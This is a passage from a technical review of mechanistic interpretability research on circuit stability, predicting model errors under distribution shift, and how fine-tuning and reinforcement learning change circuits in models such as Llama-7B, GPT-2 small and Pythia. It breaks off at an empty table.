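Transfer between templates can also work better in one direction than the other. Activations from the longer templates controlled agreement in simple sentences with a sufficiency of 85% to 93%, but activations from simple sentences reached only 53% to 59% in the longer templates.

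### Consistency as a sign of generalisation

If a model solves every version of a task in the same way, it may be more likely to handle new versions. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, turns this idea into a measure called circuit stability. Sun scores every connection $e$ by how much ablating it changes a performance measure $L$:

$$c(e) = \mathbb{E}\left[L(M_{\{e\}}(x), y) - L(M(x), y)\right]$$

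where $M$ is the model, $M_{\{e\}}$ is the model without that connection, $x$ is the input and $y$ is the right answer. The researcher divides the task into subtasks, ranks the connections by score in each, and averages the rank correlation between pairs of subtasks. If there are several ways to divide the task, the lowest average counts.

Sun tested Gemma-2-2B on adding two numbers of one to eight digits each, which gave 64 subtasks. The subtasks formed about five groups with different rankings of the model's connections, whereas a model that used one general method should have similar rankings in all of them. Sums with a longer first number were in a different group from sums with a longer second number, although the order of the numbers doesn't affect the answer. Swapping the lengths of the two numbers could change accuracy by more than 20%.

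A second experiment shows why low stability is hard to interpret by itself. Phi-1.5 evaluated expressions made of "True", "False" and logical operators. When "not" was the only operator, adding parentheses never changed an expression's value, but it changed the model's circuit and reduced accuracy by 40%. When expressions also contained "and", parentheses could change the value, so a competent model should process expressions with and without them differently. The circuits differed again, but accuracy was much steadier. Sun could tell the failure in the first case from the sensible behaviour in the second only by knowing in advance when parentheses should matter.

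The rank correlation can also make a consistent mechanism look unstable, because it gives unimportant connections as much weight as important ones. Gemma-2-2B has more than 79,000 connections by Sun's count, and noise in the scores of the unimportant ones can lower the correlation.

In a third experiment, Sun asked Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B whether statements about sport were plausible. Prompting the models to reason step by step raised accuracy and stability. But Sun divided the questions at random, so each group had a similar mix. As Sun acknowledges, the result measures how much circuits vary between samples and doesn't show that the models use the same circuit on different kinds of question.

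### Certified circuits

*Certified Circuits* tries to remove the instability that Sun measures. It keeps only the components that repeated searches agree on, and it works with any circuit search. The method makes 1,000 reduced copies of the dataset, deleting each example from each copy with probability $p_{\text{del}}$, and runs the search on every copy. If the search includes a component in more than a fraction $\tau$ of the copies, with an allowance for sampling error, the method certifies the component as part of the circuit. If the search omits a component equally consistently, the method certifies it as outside the circuit. It abstains on the remaining components and leaves them out.

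The guarantee is that the certified decisions stay the same if someone adds, removes or replaces up to $r$ examples in the original dataset, where

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor$$

In the main image experiments, $p_{\text{del}}$ was 0.6 and $\tau$ was 0.95. The fraction is then 1.17, so $r$ is 1. The guarantee therefore covers a change to a single example, and it holds with 99.9% confidence. It doesn't cover a new kind of image, so whether the circuits transfer to one has to be tested separately.

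The team found circuits for 100 ImageNet classes in ResNet-101, an image classifier, and tested them on several shifted datasets. They measured accuracy on each class with everything outside that class's circuit set to zero.

| Test images | Full model | Ordinary circuits | Certified circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% |
| ImageNet-C (corrupted images) | 57% | 72% | 92% |
| OOD-CV | 20% | 73% | 93% |
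| ImageNet-A | 7% | 60% | 94% |

These figures are weak evidence that the circuits explain the model. On ImageNet-A the full model is wrong 93% of the time, so a faithful circuit should be wrong too. The test also runs the crocodile circuit only on pictures of crocodiles, so a circuit that answered "crocodile" to every image would score 100%. The high accuracy may therefore come partly from removing evidence for other classes.

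The overlap results are more direct evidence about persistence. When the team repeated the search on the shifted images, certified circuits overlapped more with their ImageNet versions than ordinary circuits did with theirs. The largest relative gains in overlap were 100% on OOD-CV and 85% on ImageNet-A. On ImageNet-O, a dataset of anomalous images, both kinds of circuit varied greatly between classes. Relative gains don't show how high the overlap was, since an increase from 0.1 to 0.2 and one from 0.4 to 0.8 are both gains of 100%.

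Certification resembles invariant causal prediction (ICP) in keeping only what passes repeated tests. But ICP needs environments that differ, and random subsets of one dataset are nearly alike. If every cow in the dataset stands on grass, the same is true in every subset, and the search may keep choosing a neuron that detects grass. Certification removes components that depend on a few unusual examples, but it can't remove those that respond to a misleading cue found throughout the data.

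### Sparser activations on harder inputs

Researchers may also be able to tell from the activations that a model is dealing with unfamiliar inputs. Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, found that a model's last hidden state, the final vector from which it predicts the next token, becomes sparser as tasks get harder. In a sparse vector, a few coordinates carry most of the total. Their main measure is the share of the squared length that belongs to the largest $k$% of coordinates:

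$$S_{\text{Top-}k}(h) = \frac{\sum_{i \in \mathcal{T}_k} h_i^2}{\sum_i h_i^2}$$

where $\mathcal{T}_k$ is the set of those coordinates. In Qwen2.5 models, sparsity rose with the difficulty of mathematics problems, the number of wrong options in multiple-choice questions and the length of the text. It also rose when a prompt contradicted what the model had learned in training.

Most of these experiments measure difficulty, not distance from the training data. Jin and colleagues tested distance most directly, using small transformers trained on an artificial network of facts. In the largest, with 1.34 billion parameters, the top 5% of coordinates carried 29.6% of the total for memorised facts and 30.1% for unfamiliar combinations of rules. The smaller models showed no clear trend. Jin and colleagues attribute the effect to training, during which representations first become more concentrated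 and then spread out again for inputs the model has learned well.

The trend appears in averages over many prompts and is noisy for individual ones. It is also clearest in the final layer, which limits what we can learn from it about a mechanism. A sparser final vector could result either from the usual circuit working badly or from a different circuit taking over.

### Predicting mistakes from causal variables

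Knowing how a model gets its right answers may let researchers predict where it will go wrong. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with two methods, counterfactual simulation and value probing.

Both begin with a description of the task that works on ordinary prompts. For indirect objects, the model determines whether the answer is the first or the second name, then outputs the name in that place. This position is the causal variable. To find where the model represents it, Huang and colleagues use distributed alignment search. They take activations $r_{\text{base}}$ and $r_{\text{src}}$ from two prompts and swap only the part that lies in a chosen subspace:

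$$r_{\text{new}} = (I - Q^\top Q)\, r_{\text{base}} + Q^\top Q\, r_{\text{src}}$$

The rows of $Q$ span the subspace. Training adjusts $Q$ until the swap changes the model's answer as the description predicts.

Counterfactual simulation then tests a new prompt in four steps:

1. Run the model on the new prompt and note whether it answers with the first or the second name.
2. Copy the part of its activation that lies in the subspace.
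3. Insert that part into several ordinary prompts that the model answers correctly.
4. Count how often the model now gives the name in the position noted in step 1.

Suppose the model answered the new prompt with the first name. If it did so by its usual method, the copied activation should represent "first" in any prompt, so each ordinary prompt should produce its own first name. If the results vary, the model probably didn't compute the position properly, and its answer to the new prompt is more likely to be wrong. A variant uses the probabilities of the expected tokens instead of counting answers.

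Value probing takes less compute because it doesn't insert anything into other prompts. It trains a linear classifier on ordinary prompts to read "first" or "second" from the subspace. The score for a new prompt is the probability the classifier assigns to the more likely value, and a low score predicts that the model will make a mistake.

Huang and colleagues compared these methods with the model's confidence in its own answer and with a probe trained to predict correctness from the last token of the prompt. They measured each method by its area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The table lists the AUC for ordinary prompts first, then for changed ones, and gives the best result where a method has several variants.

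| Task and change | Counterfactual simulation | Value probing | Confidence | Last-token probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects, names from another language | 0.999 → 0.997 | 0.804 → 0.611 | 0.935 → 0.767 | 0.822 → 0.607 |
| Is a price within a range? Different currency | 0.907 → 0.856 | 0.888 → 0.777 | 0.804 → 0.631 | 0.955 → 0.627 |
| Recalling facts, different worked examples in the prompt | 0.924 → 0.931 | 0.603 → 0.652 | 0.836 → 0.739 | 0.895 → 0.858 |
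| Multiple choice, added distracting text | 0.785 → 0.810 | 0.798 → 0.774 | 0.810 → 0.770 | 0.804 → 0.694 |
| Following an instruction, longer prompts | 0.919 → 0.860 | 0.774 → 0.846 | 0.682 → 0.931 | 0.940 → 0.830 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method on eight of the ten changes tested. Results on ordinary prompts can mislead. In the currency example, the last-token probe beat counterfactual simulation on ordinary prompts, but it was not much better than guessing when the currency changed. The probe had presumably learned cues that were associated with correct answers only in the original format.

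Value probing was much less reliable, even though it uses the same subspace. On indirect objects with foreign names, it did worse than the model's own confidence. Finding the right variable is therefore not enough for reliable prediction. Testing whether the model can use the variable's value predicts better than classifying the value.

The advantage was smaller where researchers knew less about the mechanism. The multiple-choice questions covered subjects from law to algebra, and the description of the mechanism captured only their shared format. On ordinary multiple-choice prompts, the model's confidence predicted mistakes slightly better than counterfactual simulation did.

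Huang and colleagues found early-layer representations that controlled the model's answer when swapped but barely predicted whether it would be correct on changed prompts. They suggest this is likely because the model easily computes the variables these representations encode, even when it later makes a mistake. In the indirect object task, for example, the model might always represent the names in the prompt but sometimes choose the wrong one. Swapping the representations of the names would change the answer, but how clearly the names were represented would not help predict which answers were wrong.

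### Predictors that suppress what they predict

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) found that some predictors of a model's behaviour do not cause it. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses, using only strings that satisfied both of two rules or neither. One rule accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. The other also requires correct nesting, meaning that each closing parenthesis comes after the opening one it matches. The string "())(()" has three of each but breaks the nesting rule at its third symbol. The training data contained no strings like this, so the way a model classifies them shows which rule it learned.

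All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on data like the training set, but they disagreed on the new strings. Most followed one of the two rules. A small group judged the new strings by their first symbol alone, a method that could not have produced such high accuracy on the familiar data. Li and colleagues suspect that these models kept a circuit from early training and suppressed it only on familiar strings. If so, a circuit with no visible effect on one set of inputs determined behaviour on another.

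Li and colleagues predicted which rule a model would follow on new strings by examining its attention on familiar strings only. They looked for heads whose attention separates positions where the closing parentheses so far outnumber the opening ones from all other positions. Models with such a head were more likely to follow the nesting rule on new strings. This held among two-layer models and among three-layer models, and adding attention patterns to the training settings improved the predictions.

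The two main types of heads were violation-detecting heads, which always attend more to violations, and sign-matching heads, which do so only if the string ends on a violation and otherwise attend more to the other positions. To test whether the models used these patterns, Li and colleagues forced every head to spread its attention evenly. This reduced adherence to the nesting rule on the new strings in models with violation-detecting heads, but increased it in models with sign-matching heads. Ablating heads one at a time, or replacing their attention with its average, gave the same result. Sign-matching heads therefore predict adherence to the nesting rule even though they reduce it.

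The two findings are compatible if training that teaches a model about nesting also tends to produce sign-matching heads. Similarly, many fire engines outside a house predict serious damage, although the engines reduce it. Li and colleagues propose either that the heads are a side effect of learning the rule or that they work properly on familiar strings and malfunction on new ones. The second explanation is plausible because a quarter of the sign-matching heads switched to favouring violations on the new strings.

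In another experiment, 79 models learned to turn statements such as "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into questions. Models with attention heads that attended to the main clause's "does" were more likely to move the correct verb in unfamiliar sentences. Ablating these heads made almost no difference, so they neither helped nor hindered this behaviour.

An ablation's effect on the original inputs can also be a poor guide to its effect on new ones. Forcing attention to be uniform reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on the new strings, and the correlation between the two effects was 0.24. Li and colleagues suggest that backup circuits compensate on familiar data but become unreliable on other data. A component that looks unnecessary on the prompts used to study it may therefore be essential after a shift.

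Li's and Huang's results seem to conflict over whether predicting behaviour well requires variables that cause it, because the two teams predicted different things. Huang and colleagues predicted which of a single model's answers would be wrong, and causal variables helped because a garbled variable can itself produce a wrong answer. Li and colleagues predicted which rule each of many models had learned, and a reliable by-product of learning was enough for that.

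A by-product predicts behaviour well only while the process linking the two stays the same. If a developer removed the sign-matching heads from a model, then judging by its attention patterns, the model would seem to have stopped following the nesting rule, but it would actually follow the rule more closely. Fine-tuning could break the link in a similar way. Li and colleagues could measure how well their predictor worked because they had hundreds of models trained on the same task. A company with one large model usually has no such set of models to compare.

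## Does fine-tuning rebuild circuits or reuse them?

When fine-tuning makes a model better at a task, it may have strengthened the existing circuit for that task or built a different one. If it strengthened the existing circuit, an explanation of the original model should stay roughly true of the fine-tuned one. The view that fine-tuning mostly reuses existing circuits comes from experiments published in 2023 and early 2024 on models that are small by current standards. Later studies, in which models had to learn something new, found that fine-tuning reorganised circuits more.

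### Shortcuts that survive fine-tuning

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, compare models by which changes to the input they ignore. They assume that independent variables, such as an object's shape and its background, together produce each image. An intervention sets variable $i$ to a new value $\alpha$ and leaves the others alone. A model $f$ with weights $\theta$ is invariant to this intervention if its average loss $\mathcal{L}$ doesn't change:

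$$\mathcal{L}(f(\mathcal{D};\theta)) = \mathbb{E}_{\alpha}\,\mathcal{L}(f(\mathcal{D}_{i\to\alpha};\theta))$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset and $\mathcal{D}_{i\to\alpha}$ is the same dataset after the intervention. Two models are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to exactly the same interventions. A classifier that recognises cows by their shape and one that recognises them by the grass around them are therefore dissimilar, even if they do equally well on ordinary photographs.

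Lubana and colleagues trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They added a small box to some of the images, and its position indicated the class, which gave the classifiers a shortcut. They then fine-tuned the classifiers on 2,500 images without boxes. The table gives the accuracy of a classifier originally trained with boxes in 60% of its images. It compares ordinary fine-tuning at a low learning rate with a method the team designed to remove the shortcut.

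| Test images | Ordinary fine-tuning | Designed method |
|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.8% | 74.1% |
| Box in the place that matches the class | 98.7% | 71.5% |
| Box in a random place | 17.5% | 73.4% |
| Box in the right place, unrelated photograph | 90.1% | 8.8% |

After ordinary fine-tuning on clean images, the classifier could recognise objects, but it still relied mostly on the box whenever an image contained one. Fine-tuning didn't correct this because none of the clean images had a box that could lead to a wrong answer. A test on clean images would have missed the problem for the same reason.

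The method builds on the conjecture that two models have different invariances if the straight line between their weights passes through weights with a high loss. It pushes the new weights away from the old ones until a high-loss barrier appears between them. It also penalises differences between the classifier's average representations of images with and without boxes.

Ordinary fine-tuning did change the classifier's invariances in some settings, such as when the learning rate was high. It also changed them when every image in the original training data had a box, so the classifier had learned nothing else it could use on clean images.

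This definition of similarity only compares which input changes the models ignore, so two models could count as similar and still compute their answers with different circuits. The definition is also all-or-nothing. A model that depends mostly on the box and slightly on the object counts as similar to one with the opposite balance, because changing either one can affect both models' answers.

### A wrapper around an old ability

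In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) examined the internals of fine-tuned models. They trained small transformers on strings from an artificial grammar, with tasks such as counting how often the letter "a" occurs, then fine-tuned them to count "b". In some or all of the fine-tuning strings, "b" occurred exactly once more than "a", so a model could often get the right answer by counting "a" and adding one. Jain and colleagues call a small change like this, on top of an ability that stays in place, a wrapper.

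Whether a model used the shortcut depended on its earlier training. If that training had often included counting "b", the fine-tuned model learned to count "b" properly, as long as the shortcut failed on at least some examples. If only 0.1% of the original counting prompts had been for "b", the model usually did well only where the shortcut worked.

Three tests examined what had happened to the ability to count "a":

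- **Pruning.** The team searched for neurons whose removal would most improve counting of "a". When they had fine-tuned at a low learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored this ability and damaged the new one. The search chose neurons for exactly this effect, so the informative part is how few it needed.
- **Probing.** Linear probes on each layer's output could usually still recover the number of "a"s. They did clearly worse only when the learning rate was higher and the original training had rarely asked for "b".
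- **Revival.** The team fine-tuned the models again, this time to count "a". They compared them with a control model whose original training had taught it to count "b" instead.

Models trained often on "b" tasks recovered in 100 to 1,000 steps. Those rarely trained on them, where the evidence for a wrapper is clearest, took about 3,000. The control needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate. The paper's summary describes revival after a few gradient steps, but the models rarely trained on "b" tasks needed only about a third fewer steps than the control.

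The design of the shortcut experiment also partly guarantees that the count of "a" survives, since the shortcut needs it. In a second experiment that avoids this problem, Jain and colleagues trained models to write simple children's stories, some with a plot twist, and then fine-tuned them not to write twists. One version of this fine-tuning cut the share of stories with a twist to 12%, the same as in a control model never trained on twists. After 30 steps of training both models on twists, the share was 56% in the fine-tuned model and 31% in the control. After 300 steps it was 69% and 44%, and after 3,000 the control had caught up.

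The fine-tuned model had therefore kept something useful for writing twists. This could be an intact circuit or only some of its parts, since either would give the model a head start.

### Entity tracking before and after fine-tuning

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Shaham and colleagues, 2024) examines this question in Llama-7B, a general language model with 7 billion parameters. The task is entity tracking, keeping track of facts about several things. A prompt lists the contents of seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q…") and ends with "Box F contains the", which the model should complete with "apple".

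To find the circuit, they used path patching, which replaces a component's output with its value from another prompt, but only along the route to a chosen later component. They started with the heads that directly affect the answer and worked backwards. After they had removed heads that contributed little, 72 remained, in four groups:

1. Five structure readers work at the earlier mention of the box in question and gather information about that part of the list.
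2. Twenty position detectors, at the box's label in the final question, pick up where in the list the box appeared.
3. Seven position transmitters carry this position to the end of the prompt.
4. Forty value fetchers use the position to find the object and copy its name.

The team tested these roles with patches whose results they could predict. For example, one prompt puts a document in Box X, a pot in Box Y and a cross in Box Z, then asks about Box X, so the right answer is "document". The team inserted activations from a second prompt, which had other boxes and objects and asked about the third box. If the patched heads carry a position, the answer should become "cross", the third object in the first prompt. Position detectors and transmitters responded mainly to these patches, and value fetchers to patches that changed the object. The structure readers responded to none of the tests,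 so their role is a guess based on where they attend.

Prakash and colleagues then ran the same 72-head circuit, without adjusting it, in three fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B, fixing every other head at its average output.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Full model's accuracy | Accuracy with the 72 heads | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% | 0.97 |
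| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% | 0.88 |

Random circuits of the same size were right at most 1% of the time. The heads also kept their roles in all three fine-tuned models, and the value fetchers worked better than they had before fine-tuning. These findings about the heads are stronger evidence for reuse than the faithfulness scores, because they concern how the models produce the answer.

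New searches in Goat-7B and FLoat-7B each returned 175 heads, compared with 72 in the original circuit. The paper describes the larger circuits as roughly containing the original one. According to its lists, 54 of the 72 original heads reappear in the same group in each model, but only 27 of the 40 value fetchers do. Part of the growth comes from the method, because the new searches started with 200 candidate heads, while the original started with 90.

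Some of the extra heads may already have helped with the task before fine-tuning. When run in the original Llama-7B, the Goat-7B circuit was right 77% of the time, compared with 66% for the full model. But holding the remaining heads fixed may also have raised accuracy by disabling some that hurt it.

### Patching between models

Why did training on arithmetic make the models better at tracking boxes? To find the step that had improved, Prakash and colleagues introduced cross-model activation patching. Ordinary activation patching uses one model and two prompts, while this method uses two models and one prompt:

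1. Run Goat-7B on a prompt and store the outputs of one group of heads.
2. Run Llama-7B on the same prompt, but replace the outputs of the same heads with the stored ones.
3. Measure how often Llama-7B now gives the right answer, and compare this with its usual accuracy.

Patching value fetcher activations from the fine-tuned model into Llama-7B raised its accuracy to that of the fine-tuned model. Patching in the position transmitter activations also helped substantially. The results were similar with FLoat-7B. Llama-7B's later layers could use the patched activations, so fine-tuning had left the relevant directions at least roughly in place. Fine-tuning could have changed those directions, especially in FLoat-7B, where every weight was trainable.

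The transmitter result is more informative about where the improvement lies. Value fetchers output the object's name, so patching in their output from Goat-7B nearly gives Llama-7B the answer. That output also reflects any improvements earlier in Goat-7B. Patching the transmitters gives Llama-7B a better position signal, but it still has to find the object with its own value fetchers.

### More training on a task the model already does

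In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 small on indirect object identification (IOI), a task for which earlier researchers had traced a 26-head circuit. They searched for a new circuit at several points during fine-tuning and recorded how far the original circuit fell short of each new one. The figures below for the original circuit are calculated from that shortfall.

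| Epochs of fine-tuning | Logit difference, full model | Logit difference, original circuit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.56 | 3.10 | 87% |
| 1 | 6.32 | 5.02 | 79% |
| 3 | 11.56 | 9.30 | 80% |
| 10 | 15.51 | 13.78 | 89% |
| 25 | 19.47 | 19.08 | 98% |
| 100 | 26.83 | 26.24 | 98% |

Other heads contributed more at first, but with longer training the original heads accounted for nearly everything. Name mover 9.9 paid less attention to the repeated name and wrote the correct name more strongly. Backup head 10.10 became an ordinary name mover, and its direct effect on the logits rose from 0.4 to 1.8 after three epochs. The negative name movers, which suppress the correct answer, also grew stronger.

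GPT-2 small already solved this task almost perfectly, so fine-tuning could do little except widen the margin between the two names. Strengthening the existing circuit is an easy way to do that.

### Tasks the model has yet to learn

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) make this objection to the earlier studies in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*. They chose arithmetic tasks that Pythia-1.4B did badly on before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning with LoRA raised its accuracy from 18% to 81% on addition and subtraction with numbers up to 300, from 16% to 93% on continuing number sequences, and from 19% to 93% on least common multiples.

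The team searched for a circuit before fine-tuning and at ten checkpoints during it, each time keeping the 5% of edges with the highest scores. They measured change as

$$\text{change rate} = \frac{c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n}{n\,E_0}$$

where $n$ is the number of intervals between checkpoints, $c_t$ counts the edges that enter or leave the circuit during interval $t$, and $E_0$ is the size of the first circuit in edges. They calculated the same rate for nodes, meaning heads and MLP layers. On the three tasks above, edges changed at two to three times the rate of nodes. Most of the edge changes were in the middle layers, while the early layers hardly changed.

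The same heads can therefore stay in a circuit while taking their inputs from different places. Comparing lists of heads, as Prakash and colleagues did, would not reveal this. Edges also changed more than nodes when Wang and colleagues trained all the weights, and when they tested larger models, GPT-Neo-2.7B and OPT-6.7B. OPT-6.7B, the largest model, changed most.

Part of the gap between edges and nodes comes from how the measure works. Pythia-1.4B has about 400 heads and MLP layers but more than 200,000 possible edges between them. A head can lose most of its selected edges and still count as unchanged, because it leaves the circuit only when it loses the last one. Repeated searches on unchanged models showed that search noise also replaces edges. Wang and colleagues checked that their circuits were more stable under changes to the data than circuits from an untrained model, but that is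 an easy test to pass. The change also shrank from checkpoint to checkpoint, which is better evidence that some of it is real, because a constant amount of noise would not produce that decline.

They also used this result to decide which layers should get larger LoRA adapters. Accuracy on sums up to 300 reached 82.7% when the larger adapters went to the five layers whose edges had changed most, compared with 77.5% when they went to five random layers. The layers whose edges changed most therefore matter for learning the task, though this doesn't show that they now carry out a different algorithm.

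Wang and colleagues measured the faithfulness of a newly found circuit at each checkpoint, whereas Prakash and colleagues kept the original entity-tracking circuit fixed. Wang and colleagues' scores exceeded 80% on most tasks throughout training, and the score for addition and subtraction was 77.5% before training began. These scores could be high even if fine-tuning had completely replaced the original circuit. The model also got most of the problems wrong before fine-tuning, so a faithful circuit at that stage largely reproduced its mistakes.

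Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025) ran fixed circuits in models as training changed them, in *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* They continued pre-training several models on invented biographies, which included details such as a fictional person's birth date, city and employer. In every model, the circuits for recalling these facts changed quickly at first and then more slowly. In GPT-2 small, the slowdown came at the seventh epoch.

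For GPT-2 small, researchers ran four sets of edges at every checkpoint, using those found at the start, just before the turning point, just after it and at the end. All four sets did about equally well until the turning point. After it, all improved, but the two later sets ended up on average 54% better than the two earlier ones at ranking the right answer among the top ten. The earlier edges were therefore usable but clearly worse. However, the model couldn't have known the invented facts at the start, so the first search couldn't have found a working circuit for recalling them. Its weakness therefore isn't evidence that fine-tuning replaces a working circuit.

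The choice of task probably explains much of the disagreement. Llama-7B already tracked boxes with 66% accuracy, compared with 14% for guessing, and GPT-2 small was nearly perfect on IOI. Training can improve such models by strengthening what they already do. Pythia-1.4B had no reliable method for most of the arithmetic, so it had to combine existing parts in new ways or learn new ones. Jain and colleagues' counting models support this explanation, because the amount of earlier practice they had with the new task affected what fine-tuning did.

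But the studies also measured different things. The entity-tracking study compared mainly heads and kept the original circuit fixed, while the arithmetic study emphasised edges and did not keep the circuit fixed. Running Pythia-1.4B's original arithmetic circuit in the fine-tuned model, and comparing individual edges in the entity-tracking circuits, would help separate the effect of the task from that of the method. The type of training may also matter, and none of these experiments used reinforcement learning.

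### From a faithful circuit to an unchanged mechanism

An old circuit can remain faithful after fine-tuning even if the mechanism has changed, because the circuit may not account for most of the improvement. In the entity-tracking results, Goat-7B's accuracy was 16 percentage points higher than Llama-7B's, but the original circuit's accuracy rose by only 7 points, from 66% to 73%. The circuit's faithfulness was still 0.89, mainly because most of the performance predates fine-tuning. For FLoat-7B, the circuit accounts for 6 of the 16 points of improvement.

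A faithful circuit also needn't be the only part of the model that can produce the answer. Removing all 40 value fetchers from Llama-7B cut its accuracy to 19%, close to guessing. FLoat-7B's own circuit has a faithfulness of 1.0, but removing all 68 of its value fetchers from the full model still left the model 51% accurate. Other heads must have been able to do the same job, either alongside the value fetchers or as backups. An old circuit could likewise remain sufficient by itself after the model has come to rely mostly on a new one.

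The entity-tracking scores can't be used to detect changes in the MLP layers either, because Prakash and colleagues ablated only attention heads and left every MLP in place. If fine-tuning had moved part of the task into an MLP, the "original circuit" would have included the new computation.

Fine-tuning can even make the same heads do the opposite of what they did before. Chhabra and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small on IOI sentences with the wrong ending, such as "Mark gave flowers to Mark". After five epochs, the average logit difference had fallen from 3.55 to −11.06. Name mover 9.9 now promoted the repeated name and suppressed the other one. The negative name movers had also reversed and now suppressed the repeated name. Ablating the S-inhibition heads no longer had a significant effect.

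The standard faithfulness formula might not detect this reversal. Suppose the original circuit gave a logit difference of −10 in the corrupted model, and ablating every component gave 0. Its faithfulness would be 10/11.06, or 0.90, even though the mechanism now picks the wrong name. A researcher would have to check the sign of the logit difference or what each head does to notice the change.

A model can also pass a test that counts only right answers even though its circuit is damaged. In another experiment, Chhabra and colleagues replaced the final name with a random one that didn't appear in the sentence. After three epochs, the model still gave the highest logit to "Mary" in a sentence about John and Mary, but the lead over "Elizabeth" was only 0.3, which makes "Mary" about 1.35 times as likely. The name movers could no longer copy the right name, and the S-inhibition heads were suppressing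 both names.

When Chhabra and colleagues retrained the corrupted models on correct sentences, the heads resumed their original roles, and the new circuits had faithfulness scores of 95% and 96%. The team calls this recovery neuroplasticity. The old mechanism may have survived in a weakened form, as in the wrapper experiments. But training on the same sentences also strengthened these heads in the uncorrupted model, so the corrupted models may have recovered partly because GPT-2 small learns this solution easily.

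Conversely, a fall in faithfulness does not show that the algorithm has changed. Tigges and colleagues, who followed Pythia models through pre-training, avoided this inference by identifying the heads again at each checkpoint according to what they did. They then measured how much each step of the IOI algorithm mattered. For example, they measured the effect of ablating the S-inhibition heads' input to the name movers as a share of the effect of ablating all input to the name movers. Across models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, these shares generally stayed above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that produce the answer.

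A fixed list of heads from early in training would have lacked the later name movers, so its faithfulness could have dropped even though the algorithm persisted. A similar change in heads may explain the apparent decline of the IOI circuit in OLMo-2-1B after annealing. Such turnover seems less common in larger models, whose circuits tended to keep more of their components from one checkpoint to the next. But Tigges and colleagues saw large changes in the circuit for choosing "he" or "she" even late in training. They measured the persistence of the algorithm only for IOI, and expect that harder tasks, which allow more solutions, may behave differently.

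## Which kinds of further training change mechanisms most?

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that reinforcement learning preserved much more of a model's earlier knowledge and abilities than supervised fine-tuning did, even when both reached similar accuracy on the new task. If models forget because training overwrites their mechanisms, reinforcement learning should also leave more circuits intact.

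### Why reinforcement learning may change less

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to how far each method moves the model's output probabilities. They measure this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model, $\pi$ is the fine-tuned one and $y$ ranges over possible answers to prompt $x$. In their experiments, this divergence on the new task predicted how much a model forgot.

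In supervised fine-tuning, the answers come from outside, and training makes them more probable however improbable they were at first. In reinforcement learning, the model usually learns from its own answers. The standard update, called a policy gradient, is

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[A(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\right]$$

where $A(y)$ is how far the answer's reward exceeds the average. An answer that the model never produces contributes nothing to this average, so training mostly shifts probability between answers the model already gives.

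Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a question in one wording 30% of the time, in a second wording 10% of the time, and a wrong answer otherwise. If training makes the model always right, the divergence above becomes infinite, because the model never gives the wrong answers that the original often gave. The reverse divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$, averages over the fine-tuned model's answers and stays finite. By that measure, the always-correct model closest to the original keeps the 3:1 ratio between the wordings, with a divergence of 0.92. Supervised fine-tuning on a teacher's answers that all use the second wording would lead to a divergence of 2.30. Reinforcement learning might not find the closest solution, but even if the model ended up using only the first wording, the divergence would be only 1.20.

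On this account, the source of the answers should matter more than the training method. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that supervised fine-tuning on answers produced by reinforcement learning also reduced forgetting, which supports this. But the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was only 0.52 across its models, methods and datasets, so other factors must also contribute.

### Circuits after each method

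Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, looked for the same difference in circuits. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to answer science questions, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with Dr.GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples a group of answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

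To find a circuit, they gave each attention head $h$ a mask value $m_h$ between 0 and 1, which mixes its activations from two prompts:

$$\tilde a_h = (1 - m_h)\,a_h^{\text{base}} + m_h\,a_h^{\text{source}}$$

The prompts might ask about different molecules. Training adjusts the masks so that they swap as few heads as possible while still making the model give the answer that the second prompt's activations should produce. The swapped heads form the circuit.

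The team's measure of differential circuit vulnerability compares the masks after the two kinds of training. A head is vulnerable if

$$m_h^{\text{SFT}} < m_h^{\text{RL}} - \delta$$

where SFT is supervised fine-tuning, RL is reinforcement learning and $\delta$ is a chosen margin. The definition doesn't mention the original model, so a head that only joined the circuit during reinforcement learning would also count as vulnerable. It also ignores heads that reinforcement learning weakened more. Overlap with the original circuit is therefore more informative.

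| | Original model | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
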